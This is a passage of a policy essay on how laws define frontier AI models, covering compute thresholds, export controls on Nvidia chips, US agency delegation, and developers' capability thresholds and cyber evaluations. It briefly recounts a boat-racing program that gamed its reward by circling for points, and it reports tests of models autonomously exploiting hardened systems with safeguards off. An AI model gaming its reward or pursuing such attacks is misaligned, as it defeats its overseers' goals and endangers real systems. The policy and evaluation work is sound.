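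The EU definition follows the frontier upwards, so a model could in principle leave the category because its competitors improved, without becoming any safer.

A legislature could apply the same idea to compute and cover every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute used in the largest run to date. At the current pace, that would cover roughly the last 20 months of leading models, and the number of covered models would grow more slowly than under a fixed figure. But a developer planning a training run would have to guess how much compute its rivals were using, because they keep that secret. One very large run by a single company could also release all its competitors from their duties at once. A regulator could remove the guesswork by publishing a figure once a year, though the threshold could then be up to a year out of date.

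*Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* describes a more direct way to single out unfamiliar models. The US Toxic Substances Control Act treats a chemical as new if it is missing from a list that the Environmental Protection Agency maintains. An AI regulator could likewise list the models it understands and apply stricter duties to the rest, adding models to the list as officials learned about them. Officials would still have to judge when they understood a model well enough to list it, so this approach replaces a numeric threshold with a judgment-based standard.

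Another proposal is to use "effective compute", which adjusts the operation count for better algorithms. If a company trains a model with 2 × 10^25 operations and its methods are four times as efficient as those behind a reference model, the effective compute is 8 × 10^25. Heim advises regulators against using it for now. The efficiency factor depends on which performance test they choose, and they can calculate it only after training, possibly with the help of trade secrets. Publishing it would also show competitors how far a company's algorithms had advanced. These objections are persuasive, because a numeric threshold is useful mainly when developers can predict whether they will cross it and outsiders can check whether they have.

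### Is compute good enough as a first filter?

Sara Hooker, a computer scientist and critic of compute thresholds, argues that the relationship between training compute and risk is unstable and that risk does not always rise with compute, as Ansari reports in *Beyond Training*. CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank, objects that a single quantitative measure departs from the EU Act's original approach of defining AI systems without reference to any particular technology.

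Ball's economic objection is that a compute threshold gives AI developers another reason to use less compute for the same result, which they already want to do because compute costs money. Banks, by contrast, generally want to grow even though American law regulates them more strictly as they do. Ball also sees no good way to update the figure. If regulators keep raising it, the law will cover only the largest firms, which he thinks already test their models seriously, while smaller firms soon reach the same capabilities with less compute. If regulators leave it alone, the law will eventually cover much of the industry.

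Most defenders accept that compute is a crude measure and argue only for a limited use of it. Heim recommends using a threshold to decide which models deserve a closer look, and then capability tests to decide which of those need restrictions. One advantage of the threshold is that a very large training run is a reason for caution about abilities nobody has anticipated, while testers find only the dangers they think to look for. Transformer's essay *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, written soon after the veto of SB 1047, adds that testing every new model for dangerous capabilities would ruin many start-ups, and that most of the models tested would be harmless. Measures such as the number of users can't replace compute because nobody knows them until after release.

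In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) defend thresholds for process regulation, which governs how developers go about their work, but not for substantive regulation, which limits what they may do. In food law, a nutrition label is process regulation and a ban on an ingredient is substantive. They concede that a poor proxy is a serious problem for a rule that blocks a model's release. If a rule only requires developers to register a model, they think the worst result is unnecessary paperwork for some companies, which they consider negligible compared with the risks. They add that compute and cost may be the only workable proxies until governments can evaluate models well themselves.

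This is a good answer to over-inclusion but a much weaker one to under-inclusion. Later tests can correct the mistake when the filter catches a harmless model, but nobody runs those tests on a dangerous model that it misses, so the regulator may never learn of the mistake. Transformer proposes also covering models that match the capabilities of those above the threshold, as the May version of SB 1047 did, though the essay calls this "a bit of a fudge". The EU lets the Commission designate such models individually.

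The American state laws don't really use compute as a filter in Heim's sense, because they don't follow it with a capability test. A model trained with more than 10^26 operations stays covered even if it proves harmless. Heim is more comfortable with using compute alone when the threshold is high and the burden is low, and California's law roughly fits that description. Illinois's yearly audit is harder to justify that way, and the case for it depends more on the revenue test that limits it to large companies.

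### When the measure itself stops working

*The Governance Misspecification Problem* names the general failure, in which a legal rule relies on a proxy that doesn't serve the rule's purpose. The term comes from AI research. In 2016, OpenAI researchers trained a program to play a boat-racing game and rewarded it for points, assuming it would earn them by racing. The program scored higher by circling to collect the same bonuses repeatedly, and it never finished the course.

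American controls on supercomputer exports are the closest legal precedent for a compute threshold. They were meant to keep supercomputers from countries that might use them to design missiles or nuclear weapons. In 1991 the government defined a supercomputer as a machine that could exceed 195 million theoretical operations per second. Ordinary commercial computers soon reached that speed, and the controls began to hurt American manufacturers while keeping little computing power from anyone. The government raised the limit to 1,500 million in 1994, 7,000 million in 1996 and 12,300 million in 1999, and then three times in 2000, ending at 85,000 million. The final limit was about 436 times the original, so it had doubled roughly every year.

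By the late 1990s, buyers could link many unrestricted computers into a cluster that outperformed most supercomputers. Raising the figure couldn't solve this problem, because the speed of each machine no longer indicated much about the computing power a country could assemble. The government still kept the old measure until 2006, and *The Governance Misspecification Problem* counts nearly seven years in which the controls no longer served their purpose.

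Training compute could fail in the same way if answering time, distillation or some new method becomes the main source of capability. Changing the figure from 10^26 to 10^27 would not fix that, so officials need the power to change the measure as well as the figure. The law should also state its purpose, as *The Governance Misspecification Problem* recommends, because officials otherwise have no way to know whether to raise or lower the figure.

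### Who has the power to change the number

| Law | Who can change the figure | Can they change the measure as well? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The European Commission, by delegated act | Partly: it may add benchmarks and indicators |
| California SB 53 | The legislature, after a yearly review by the Department of Technology | Yes, by passing a new law |
| California SB 1047, final version (vetoed) | A state agency, from 2027 | No: it could have set only the compute figures |
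| A future federal law | Congress, or an agency that Congress authorises | Depends on how Congress words the authority |

The European Commission has the broadest power of any regulator in the table. It can change non-essential parts of an EU law by delegated act, without a new vote on the law, although the European Parliament or the member states' governments can block the act. Under Article 51(3), reproduced at ai-act-law.eu, the Commission "shall" amend the thresholds when necessary to reflect the state of the art, and the article mentions better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons. Heim objects that efficient hardware makes an operation cheaper but no more useful, so it is no reason to think that models of a given size are more capable. That is correct if the threshold only measures capability, but if it is also meant to spare small companies, cheaper hardware matters because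 more of them can afford to exceed it.

The Commission has been slow to use this power. In a document dated 20 January 2025, the French government asked it to update the threshold by 2 August, when the duties on model providers would begin (Bertuzzi and Comte, 2025, *EU threshold for AI models with 'systemic risk' needs reviewing, France urges*). A month later, LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* (2025) said that efficiency gains, distillation and reinforcement learning were undermining the threshold and that the Commission was short of resources.

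*EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that in late July the Commission planned to brief the member states on 18 September about updating the threshold. France and Germany wanted a higher figure to ease the burden on their own companies. Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited AI researchers, was among the experts who supported a revision. The threshold was still 10^25 when the duties took effect on 2 August.

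In February 2026, *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported on an internal Commission document that set priorities for the year. According to *AI View* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm Simmons & Simmons, the document tentatively planned a 2026 delegated act on the threshold and postponed work on the qualitative criteria that would supplement it. By 9 April, the Commission still had not committed to a new figure. It gained the power to enforce the duties in August, and the Act's consolidated text still gave the threshold as 10^25 in November 2026.

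Twenty-two months had passed since France's request. If training compute kept doubling every six months, the largest runs grew about thirteenfold in that time. Ansari notes in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that Erben and colleagues had recommended raising the threshold tenfold, to 10^26, with periodic reviews. Even if the Commission had adopted that figure on the day France asked, the largest runs would have outgrown the increase by late 2026, so the periodic reviews matter more than the number.

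Political pressure also mostly favors raising the threshold. Companies above it have a reason to ask for a higher one, and governments that want to protect their national companies may support them, while companies below it have no reason to ask for a lower one. The qualitative criteria that the Commission postponed would have been most useful for identifying capable models that a compute threshold misses, so the delay probably does more to prolong under-inclusion than over-inclusion.

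Through its annual review, California's Department of Technology can recommend a new definition with a different threshold, but the legislature has to pass it. New York and Illinois wrote the threshold into their own statutes, so a change in California wouldn't alter theirs, and a developer that releases its models everywhere would have to follow whichever law covered the most models. Mandatory reviews can also become a formality, and *The Governance Misspecification Problem* notes that American agencies often treat reviews of their rules this way.

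The final version of SB 1047 would have given officials more power. From January 2027, California's Government Operations Agency would have set the compute figures by regulation, and the original figures would have stayed in force until it did. This would have prevented a gap in coverage if the agency was late, but it could also have left outdated figures in force. The agency could not have changed the $100 million cost floor, which the bill fixed in its text.

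Legislatures can act quickly when a mistake is embarrassing enough. Nevada passed the first American law on driverless cars in 2011 and defined them so loosely that the law also covered ordinary new cars with automatic collision avoidance. The state repealed the law and passed a better definition. A compute threshold that gradually becomes outdated is unlikely to cause the same embarrassment.

### How US courts limit agencies that redefine terms

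A threshold in federal law could also be slow to change. The Great American AI Act, a draft bill in the House of Representatives, sets a threshold of 10^26 operations, and Congress could let an agency update that figure. The agency would normally have to publish a proposal, invite comments, respond to them, publish the final rule and wait another 30 to 60 days for it to take effect. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* puts the time from proposal to final rule at several months to several years. A White House office also reviews economically significant rules, which typically adds months. At the current pace, the largest training run would grow sixteenfold if the process took two years.

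Agencies can skip some of these steps for good cause. In October 2023, new controls on AI chip exports took effect less than a week after the Commerce Department announced them. Congress can also shorten the procedure or set a deadline in the statute.

Court challenges are harder to avoid. Until 2024, federal courts had to accept an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous statute. This doctrine was called *Chevron* deference, after a 1984 Supreme Court case. The Supreme Court ended it in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. Courts now decide for themselves what a statute means, and the agency's view counts only as far as it persuades them.

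A dispute about electric motors shows what has changed. Congress had told the Department of Energy to set efficiency standards for "small electric motors", but its definition left some cases unclear. In 2010 the department decided that the term covered motors of 0.25 to 3 horsepower. A manufacturers' association sued, arguing that anything above 1 horsepower was too powerful to count as small. The department won because the court found the statute ambiguous and the department's reading reasonable. Today the judges would choose the definition that they thought fitted the statute better.

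The same could happen with AI. Suppose Congress copied the May 2024 version of SB 1047 and covered any model likely to perform as well as a 10^26-operation model did in 2024. An agency might study recent algorithms and announce that 3 × 10^25 operations were now enough to reach that performance. If the statute didn't expressly let the agency set that figure, a developer at 4 × 10^25 could sue, and a judge with no technical training might have to decide how much compute a model needs to match one from 2024. Agencies may choose cautious figures to avoid such lawsuits.

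Congress can prevent most of the problem by expressly telling an agency to define the term. *Loper Bright* leaves such instructions intact, so *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* argues that Justice Elena Kagan's dissent somewhat overstates the decision's effect in warning that courts would now play a commanding role in AI regulation. Congress would still need to word the instruction carefully, because an authority to adjust "the quantity of compute" may not let the agency switch to another measure if compute stops being a useful one. The supercomputer controls had this problem.

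Very broad authority carries a different risk, which is that courts may reject it. Under the nondelegation doctrine, Congress may not hand its legislative power to an agency without an "intelligible principle." The Supreme Court has struck down statutes on that ground only twice, both times in 1935, but some justices want a stricter test. Under the newer major questions doctrine, courts expect clear authorization from Congress before an agency decides matters of great economic and political importance. The Center for Data Innovation wants Congress to direct the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body, to develop a definition based on dangerous capabilities and keep it current. For that definition to survive a lawsuit, the statute would probably have to specify which dangers count, make the definition binding, and authorize officials to change the measure as well as the number.

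## Do companies adjust their products to stay below a numeric limit?

Nvidia, which designs most of the chips that developers use to train advanced AI, has at least twice created new products to fit under numeric limits in the US controls on chip exports to China. The older controls on supercomputers, by contrast, lost their purpose mainly because ordinary computers got faster.

### Nvidia's chips for China

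The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, announced the first limits on 7 October 2022. It wanted to stop China from using American chips to train AI for weapons and military planning. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) required a licence for chips that reached two limits at once.

One limit was on processing performance, which BIS calculated by multiplying the number of operations a chip could perform per second, in trillions, by the number of bits in the numbers it was working on. BIS set this limit at 4,800, which a chip performing 600 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers would exactly reach. The other limit was on interconnect speed, the rate at which a chip exchanges data with other chips. Covington's *US Imposes Additional Export Controls Restrictions on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing*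 (2022) gives this limit as 600 gigabytes per second. Interconnect speed matters because training a large model takes thousands of chips that constantly exchange partial results, and slow links leave fast processors idle.

A chip needed a licence only if it reached both limits, so a seller could avoid the controls by staying below one of them. Nvidia legally did this for the Chinese market with the A800 and H800, versions of its A100 and H100 with slower interconnects. But within a year, BIS concluded that chips below its limits could offer "nearly comparable" capability for training AI models.

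On 17 October 2023 BIS announced new limits. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, it dropped interconnect speed, the measure that Nvidia had designed around. It kept the processing measure under the name "total processing performance" and added "performance density", that figure divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) explains that the density measure stops buyers from getting round the limit with a larger number of smaller chips.

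Suppose a designer divides a chip with a performance of 4,800 and an area of 780 square millimetres into three equal chips. Each has a performance of 1,600, far below the old limit, but together they can do the same work as the original. Each has a density of 1,600 ÷ 260, or about 6.2. This is above the new density limit of 5.92, so each still needs a licence.

For data-centre chips going to China, the 2023 limits worked as follows.

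| Total processing performance | Performance density | What the seller needed |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any | A full licence, which BIS would usually refuse |
| 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | A full licence, which BIS would usually refuse |
| 2,400 to just under 4,800 | 1.6 to just under 5.92 | Notice to BIS 25 days before shipping |
| 1,600 to just under 4,800 | 3.2 to just under 5.92 | Notice to BIS 25 days before shipping |
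| Any other combination | | Nothing under these limits |

Closing one gap made the rule more complicated. BIS could have lowered the old limit from 4,800 to 1,600, but CSET says this would have covered discontinued data-centre chips and gaming chips that the government did not want to control. BIS instead used density, which separates newer chips from older ones. It also exempted chips with a performance below 4,800 that are not "designed or marketed" for data centres. That phrase is a judgment-based standard, and applying it means examining a chip's features and advertising. Even so, CSET reviewed over 100 chips and found that the new limits covered some powerful gaming chips and weaker data-centre chips, as well as those needed to train frontier models.

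Companies had already complained that the 2022 version was too hard to follow. One commenter told BIS that only a small group of specialists could fully understand it and that cautious firms would refuse legal sales. BIS disagreed but simplified some of the calculations.

Nvidia responded to the 2023 limits with the H20, which Wccftech's *NVIDIA to Take a Hit Worth Billions of Dollars* describes as a severely restricted version of the H100. Nvidia cut the processing performance, which the new limits measured. The industry analyst Richard Windsor, cited in Mobile World Live's *Nvidia to write off $5.5B as US expands chip curbs*, estimated it at 14% of that of Nvidia's high-end chip. The H20 still had fast connections, which BIS no longer limited. In 2022, when the rule measured connection speed instead, Nvidia had slowed the connections and kept the processing performance.

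A product designed to fit under a limit can still serve the limit's purpose. A driver who slows to 99 km/h because the limit is 100 has done what lawmakers wanted. The rule failed with the A800 and H800 because those chips could still do most of what BIS was trying to prevent. The 2023 limits partly succeeded with the H20, since a chip with a seventh of the processing power is much less useful for training. They were less successful at restricting its use for running finished models, which depends heavily on how fast a chip can read its memory, because they did not measure that speed either.

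### The 2025 letters

The export regulations also let BIS tell an individual company that it needs a licence for something the published numeric limits allow. BIS can send these notices, which export lawyers call "is informed" letters, at its discretion and without first publishing a proposal or inviting comments.

On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell the H20 to China, and five days later it added that the requirement would last indefinitely. According to Nvidia's filing, quoted in TipRanks' *Nvidia sees Q1 charges of $5.5B due to H20 products* (2025), the government cited the risk that buyers would use the chips in a Chinese supercomputer or divert them to one. The requirement also applied to chips with similar memory and interconnect bandwidth, and the Commerce Department confirmed that it covered AMD's MI308 (Nellis and Freifeld, *Nvidia faces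 $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*).

The government had therefore gone back to interconnect speed, the measure that BIS had removed eighteen months earlier. It could do this in days by sending a letter. Rewriting the limits in 2023 had taken a year, and the new limits took another month to come into force.

Speed matters in export control because buyers who are warned can act before the controls take effect. BIS explained in 2023 that delaying its first controls by six months would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile. Advance notice is normally one of the main advantages of a rule, but it is a drawback when it goes to the buyers the government wants to stop.

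The letter was expensive for Nvidia and hard to foresee. Nvidia expected to lose up to $5.5 billion on stock and purchase commitments, and eventually recorded a $4.5 billion charge, according to Game Industry Library (2025), which summarised a later filing. Windsor thought Nvidia was unlikely to find other markets for the H20 because its performance was so low, which suggests that a product built to fit a legal limit may be worth little once the limit changes.

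Occasional letters can stop a particular product of this kind without doing much to discourage companies from designing the next one. Suppose a company expects to make $10 billion from a chip if sales continue and to lose $5 billion if officials send a letter blocking it. The company would expect to profit from building the chip unless it thought the chance of a letter was two in three or higher.

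### How officials used their discretion afterwards

The licence requirement also gave the government bargaining power. In August 2025 President Trump confirmed that Nvidia would pay the government 15% of its revenue from the licensed sales. Nvidia's forecast assumed no H20 sales, according to Daily Sabah's *AI bellwether Nvidia still rides strong but shares retreat*. By November Nvidia had earned only about $50 million from the H20 under licence.

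In January 2026 BIS stopped presuming that it would refuse licences for the stronger H200 chip and began to consider them case by case, with extra security conditions. By 11 May it had approved the sale of 879,868 H200s and comparable AMD chips to companies with Chinese ties, about a quarter of the number requested, according to a congressional report described in ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026). Approval did not always lead to a sale, but officials were approving a chip that exceeded the published limits a year after they had blocked a weaker one that Nvidia designed to satisfy them.

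Even Nvidia had trouble predicting what it could sell in China. In August 2026 it told investors that its forecast for the next quarter assumed no revenue from data-centre computing products there. It then sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips in China that quarter before it stopped shipping them (Betz, 2026, *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*). Some of the gap may reflect a cautious forecast, but investors could not have used any published number to predict what would happen.

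Chinese companies could also use advanced chips without importing them, by renting computing power from data centres in other countries. BIS asked for comments on this in its 2023 rule, and CSET expected restrictions within about a year, but they took three. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) came into force on 19 November 2026, during a scandal over Nvidia's links to Megaspeed, a Singapore company that Chinese firms used for remote access.

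Under the new rule, a seller needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that provides companies based in China, or in certain other countries, with more than 12 million units of total processing performance. That equals 2,500 chips, each at the old limit of 4,800. The rule combines the totals of data centres that are networked to operate as one, to stop operators from dividing the work among several sites. It also lets the Secretary of Commerce add to a separate list of countries to which chip exports need a licence, so officials can again use their discretion to go beyond the published terms.

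A company that knows exactly what officials count will naturally organise its business around it. On the day the new threshold took effect, Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026) suggested that operators with several sites assess whether their sites would be counted together under the rule, and whether to separate the computing that serves Chinese customers. This is ordinary compliance advice, and separating customers might even make the rule easier to enforce.

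The November rule allows more time than the H20 letter. It gives some shipments already on their way 30 days to arrive, and data centres that already serve Chinese customers 90 days to get a licence. An AI regulator with a similar power to regulate models below a threshold could offer a similar grace period. It could also publish its grounds for using the power, so that developers would at least know which features of a model might attract attention.

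### Have AI developers held training runs below a threshold?

There is little public evidence on whether companies adjust their products to stay below a numeric limit, and most of it is indirect. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) reports that at the end of December 2024, about 20 models appeared to exceed the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations and no known model exceeded the US threshold of 10^26. Grok 3 passed 10^26 less than two months later.

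The leading developers evidently did not treat 10^25 as a ceiling. But the EU's duties on model providers did not begin until August 2025, so those 20 models are weak evidence of what developers do once crossing the threshold has consequences. Grok 3 is even weaker evidence, because passing 10^26 triggered no duties in the United States when it was released. President Trump had revoked the executive order containing that threshold a month earlier, and California had not yet passed SB 53.

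The earlier absence of models above 10^26 doesn't show avoidance either. No known model crossed that threshold in the almost fifteen months the order's reporting duty was in force. Developers may have been holding back, but it's also possible that nobody was ready to train a model that large, since the largest runs of 2024 were only about half that size.

A count of models above a threshold also leaves out any models that developers deliberately kept below it. The legal scholar Sandra Wachter, quoted by Pistillo and Villalobos, argues that a compute threshold encourages providers to optimise their models to fall under it without making them less dangerous. The incentive is real, but it doesn't show how many companies have acted on it.

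Nvidia's behaviour was much easier to interpret. It sold the same basic chip in two versions, and the one for China had slower connections. No customer wants slower connections, so the export limit was the only plausible reason for them. But every developer wants to use less compute, whether or not there is a threshold. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (Pistillo et al.) cites research finding that nine months of algorithmic progress improves language models as much as doubling the training compute. A developer that needed 1.5 × 10^25 operations for a certain model could then build an equally good one nine months later with 7.5 × 10^24. This would put the new model below the EU's threshold even if the developer had not considered the law.

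Economists who study tax thresholds look for bunching, meaning unusually many cases just below the line and unusually few just above it. If 30 models used between 8 × 10^24 and 10^25 operations in training and only five used between 10^25 and 1.25 × 10^25, ordinary efficiency gains would be a poor explanation, since there is no reason for them to produce a drop at a round number. This test needs many models and accurate figures, but developers often keep their training compute secret. If an outside estimate could be wrong by a factor of two, a model listed at 9 × 10^24 might have used anything from 4.5 × 10^24 to 1.8 × 10^25, and errors that large would hide most bunching.

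Companies are probably more likely to stay below a limit when exceeding it would be expensive. If Nvidia's chips exceed the export limits, it could lose most of its Chinese market. A developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations has to write reports and, if it is a large company, follow a safety framework, but this costs little compared with the training run. A company competing for the lead has little reason to accept a much weaker model to avoid these duties. A small developer near the EU's threshold has more reason to stay below it, because the EU's duties apply regardless of revenue.

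That developer would also give up very little capability by stopping just short of the threshold, since models just above and just below it perform almost identically. A regulator should worry more about a developer that keeps all the capability of a much larger model by moving work to where it doesn't count toward the threshold.

### Closing the gaps in a compute threshold

Pistillo and Villalobos examined the EU AI Act and President Biden's executive order and identified four places where the law may not count such work. They describe these gaps as potential loopholes.

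| Gap | Why the law may miss it | Recommended remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | The executive order did not say whether further training after the main run counted | Count it once it exceeds 15% of the original training compute |
| Reusing a model to train another | Neither law said how to treat reuse when the first model was below the threshold | Allow for compute savings of up to about tenfold |
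| Enlarging a trained model | The order did not clearly add the stages together, and neither law covered cases where both models were below the threshold | Count the stages, and allow for savings of 20% to 76% |
| Extra computation when a model answers | Neither law counted it | Take it into account alongside training compute |

The simplest remedy is to define training compute broadly. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* notes that there was no agreed standard for measuring it and that most estimates include only the final main training run, so two honest developers could report different totals for the same work. The EU's definition includes fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data, and California's SB 53 also counts later fine-tuning. Counting all fine-tuning seems better than counting it only when it uses at least 15% of the original training compute. Pistillo and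 Villalobos chose 15% because they found a statistically significant improvement of about 2% at roughly that level. But they also show three families of models in which fine-tuning with less than 10% of the original compute could noticeably improve scores, particularly on narrow tasks. A 15% floor would also give developers another limit to stay under.

The adjustments for reused and enlarged models are harder to apply. If enlarging a model saves 20% of the compute, 3 × 10^24 operations are equivalent to 3.75 × 10^24, which is below the EU's threshold, but if it saves 76%, they are equivalent to 1.25 × 10^25, which is above it. Someone has to choose a figure within that range, and the researchers acknowledge that their estimates come from experiments not designed to measure these savings. An adjusted count would miss fewer capable models but, like effective compute, would be harder for developers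 to predict and for outsiders to check.

A drafter could instead borrow from tax law and tell the regulator to disregard any arrangement whose main purpose is to stay below the threshold. This would work against a company whose emails discuss the plan, but otherwise the regulator would have to prove that the company chose a cheaper training method to avoid the law and not just because it was good engineering. A law that covers models of equivalent capability avoids the question of motive, which doesn't affect how dangerous a model is. However, it requires someone to judge capability, and developers may be able to distort the capability tests too.

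Regulators could also collect the compute figures that outsiders lack if a law required developers to file a short confidential notice of any training run above, say, a tenth of the threshold, including whether they started from an existing model. The regulator would then have a record of a developer that stopped at 9 × 10^24 operations, and could see whether many others had stopped at the same point. The 25-day notice for mid-range chips similarly gave BIS information about products that didn't need a full licence.

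## How consistent are judgments about what an AI model can do?

If a law covers models of equivalent capability, someone has to decide how capable a model is. Legislatures have little experience of this, but AI developers have done it under voluntary safety frameworks, in which they describe dangerous abilities and promise stronger safeguards once a model has them. Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, counts 11 other companies that have since adopted similar ones. These companies' decisions are the longest record of judgment-based triggers in AI.

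### How developers word their thresholds

A capability threshold describes a level of ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has two for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one if it could "significantly help" people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use a weapon that could do catastrophic damage. In the February 2026 wording, a model reached the higher one if it could significantly help more capable groups, such as expert-backed teams with moderate resources, make weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19.

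OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels, High and Critical. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model can reach Critical in cybersecurity in two ways. The first is to find flaws that defenders don't know about (zero-days) and write working exploits for them without human help, at every level of severity and in many hardened critical systems. The second is to plan and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets, given only a general goal. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. According to *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's framework covers the same main dangers as the other two, namely weapons, cyberattacks and autonomous action.

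All of these are standards. "Significantly", "many" and "hardened" leave as much to judgment as "reasonable speed" does. Anthropic's threshold for automated research also requires judgment, even though it is stated in numbers. It applies to a model that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one, and nobody can run the same year twice, with and without the model, to measure how much it sped up progress. Anthropic concedes that it cannot yet specify which tests will show that a model has passed a threshold, and that one company's idea of a good risk assessment may differ greatly from another's.

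The company itself decides whether a model has reached a threshold. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation to leadership, according to Longterm Wiki. At Anthropic, a Responsible Scaling Officer oversees compliance, and an outside party checks once a year whether the company followed its main procedures. A company could pass that check even if it had misjudged what its models can do.

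### Anthropic's decisions on biological weapons

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its ASL-3 safeguards (the third of its AI Safety Levels) without having decided that the model needed them. Its policy at the time required these safeguards if a model reached a threshold or if the company had not yet established that the model was far enough below it. Opus 4 did clearly better than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7, on the main tests, so Anthropic "could not rule out the need" for ASL-3. The tests included trials of how much the model helped people plan to acquire a biological weapon, long virology tasks, and red-teaming, in which experts try to get dangerous help out of a model.

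As a precaution, Anthropic added classifiers that monitor conversations and block help with weapons. It also added more than 100 security controls to stop thieves from copying Opus 4. The company kept the option of removing the safeguards if later tests showed that the model was below the threshold.

The 2025 policy effectively required proof of safety. This made the decision easier to reach, because people who disagreed about how dangerous Opus 4 was could still agree that they weren't sure.

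By 2026 Anthropic was treating its leading models as past the lower threshold, so the difficult decisions were about the higher one, which it reworded in May. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* reports that a model now meets the higher threshold only if it can stand in for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. The previous version focused on help for moderately resourced, expert-backed teams. Anthropic calls the change a clarification, but it looks more like a higher threshold, since an assistant can help a team a great deal without being able to replace its best scientist.

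The difference mattered for the next major model, Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic judged that it was below the higher threshold, but said this was much less clear than for earlier models. Anthropic also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Under the February wording, that would have come close to admitting that the model had crossed the threshold, although significant help in general is not the same as significant help with a novel weapon.

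Anthropic was uncertain about both models, but it treated Opus 4 as above a threshold in 2025 and Mythos 5 as below one in 2026. The practical effect was smaller than this suggests, because Mythos 5 already had ASL-3 safeguards, and under the February policy the higher threshold mainly extended similar protections to more uses. But a regulator that shifted the burden of proof in this way would be treating similar evidence differently for different models.

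Anthropic built later decisions on that one. It judged that Claude Opus 5 posed no more chemical or biological risk than Mythos 5 and gave it the same protections as before. It then found that Claude Opus 5.5 did not reach the higher threshold either. Judging each model against the last saves work and keeps decisions consistent, but a mistake about Mythos 5 would carry over to any model Anthropic cleared by comparison with it.

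These decisions also rely heavily on a few people's opinions. MCNAIR reviewed the public evidence on Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic also placed below the higher threshold, and found that the company's conclusion depended mostly on red-teaming, in which the model failed to show expert-level ideas and strategic judgment. Automated tests are easier for an outsider to repeat, but the strongest models now get top marks on many of them, so those tests can't show which of these models is dangerous.

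### OpenAI's "Critical" rating and the British test

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, a model in development. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, concluded that Astra was the first model to reach that level.

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits for known flaws. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen some of the answers in training, so it built a second test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. Astra again did far better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Experts also had Astra attack a hardened browser and operating system, and it found previously unknown flaws in both. It took over the host computer when the browser opened a file, and gained full control of the operating system from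 an ordinary user account.

OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra two days later despite its Critical rating, because it had also judged that its safeguards reduced the risk enough. A law built on capability thresholds would also require someone to judge whether safeguards are sufficient, which may be harder than judging capability.

The security company Irregular tested the same model with OpenAI's cooperation and was more reserved. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but none in the most difficult group. Irregular concluded that the model posed a meaningful risk to real systems but that its abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". OpenAI's threshold is about hardened targets, and Irregular did not rate the model against it. The two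 findings are compatible if OpenAI's browser was hardened but not *fully* hardened. Still, an official who had read only Irregular's report could reasonably have put GPT-6 Astra below Critical.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, published a third assessment on 1 December. AISI and the security firm SpecterOps had spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network, and the National Cyber Security Centre had reviewed the design. AISI's earlier networks contained a planted weak route for models to find, but Zero Energy had none, so a model had to discover its own. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives these results.

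| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI said the results supported OpenAI's Critical rating for both Astra models.

Twelve successes in 12 runs are strong evidence about this network, because a model with a 78% success rate would succeed in all 12 only about 5% of the time. The result's meaning for other networks is less certain. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that the institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head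 start. Testing without safeguards is right for measuring capability, since someone who stole the model could remove them. The missing security team matters more for the rating, because a real target is arguably hardened in part by people who notice intruders and respond.

### How the assessor's choices change the result

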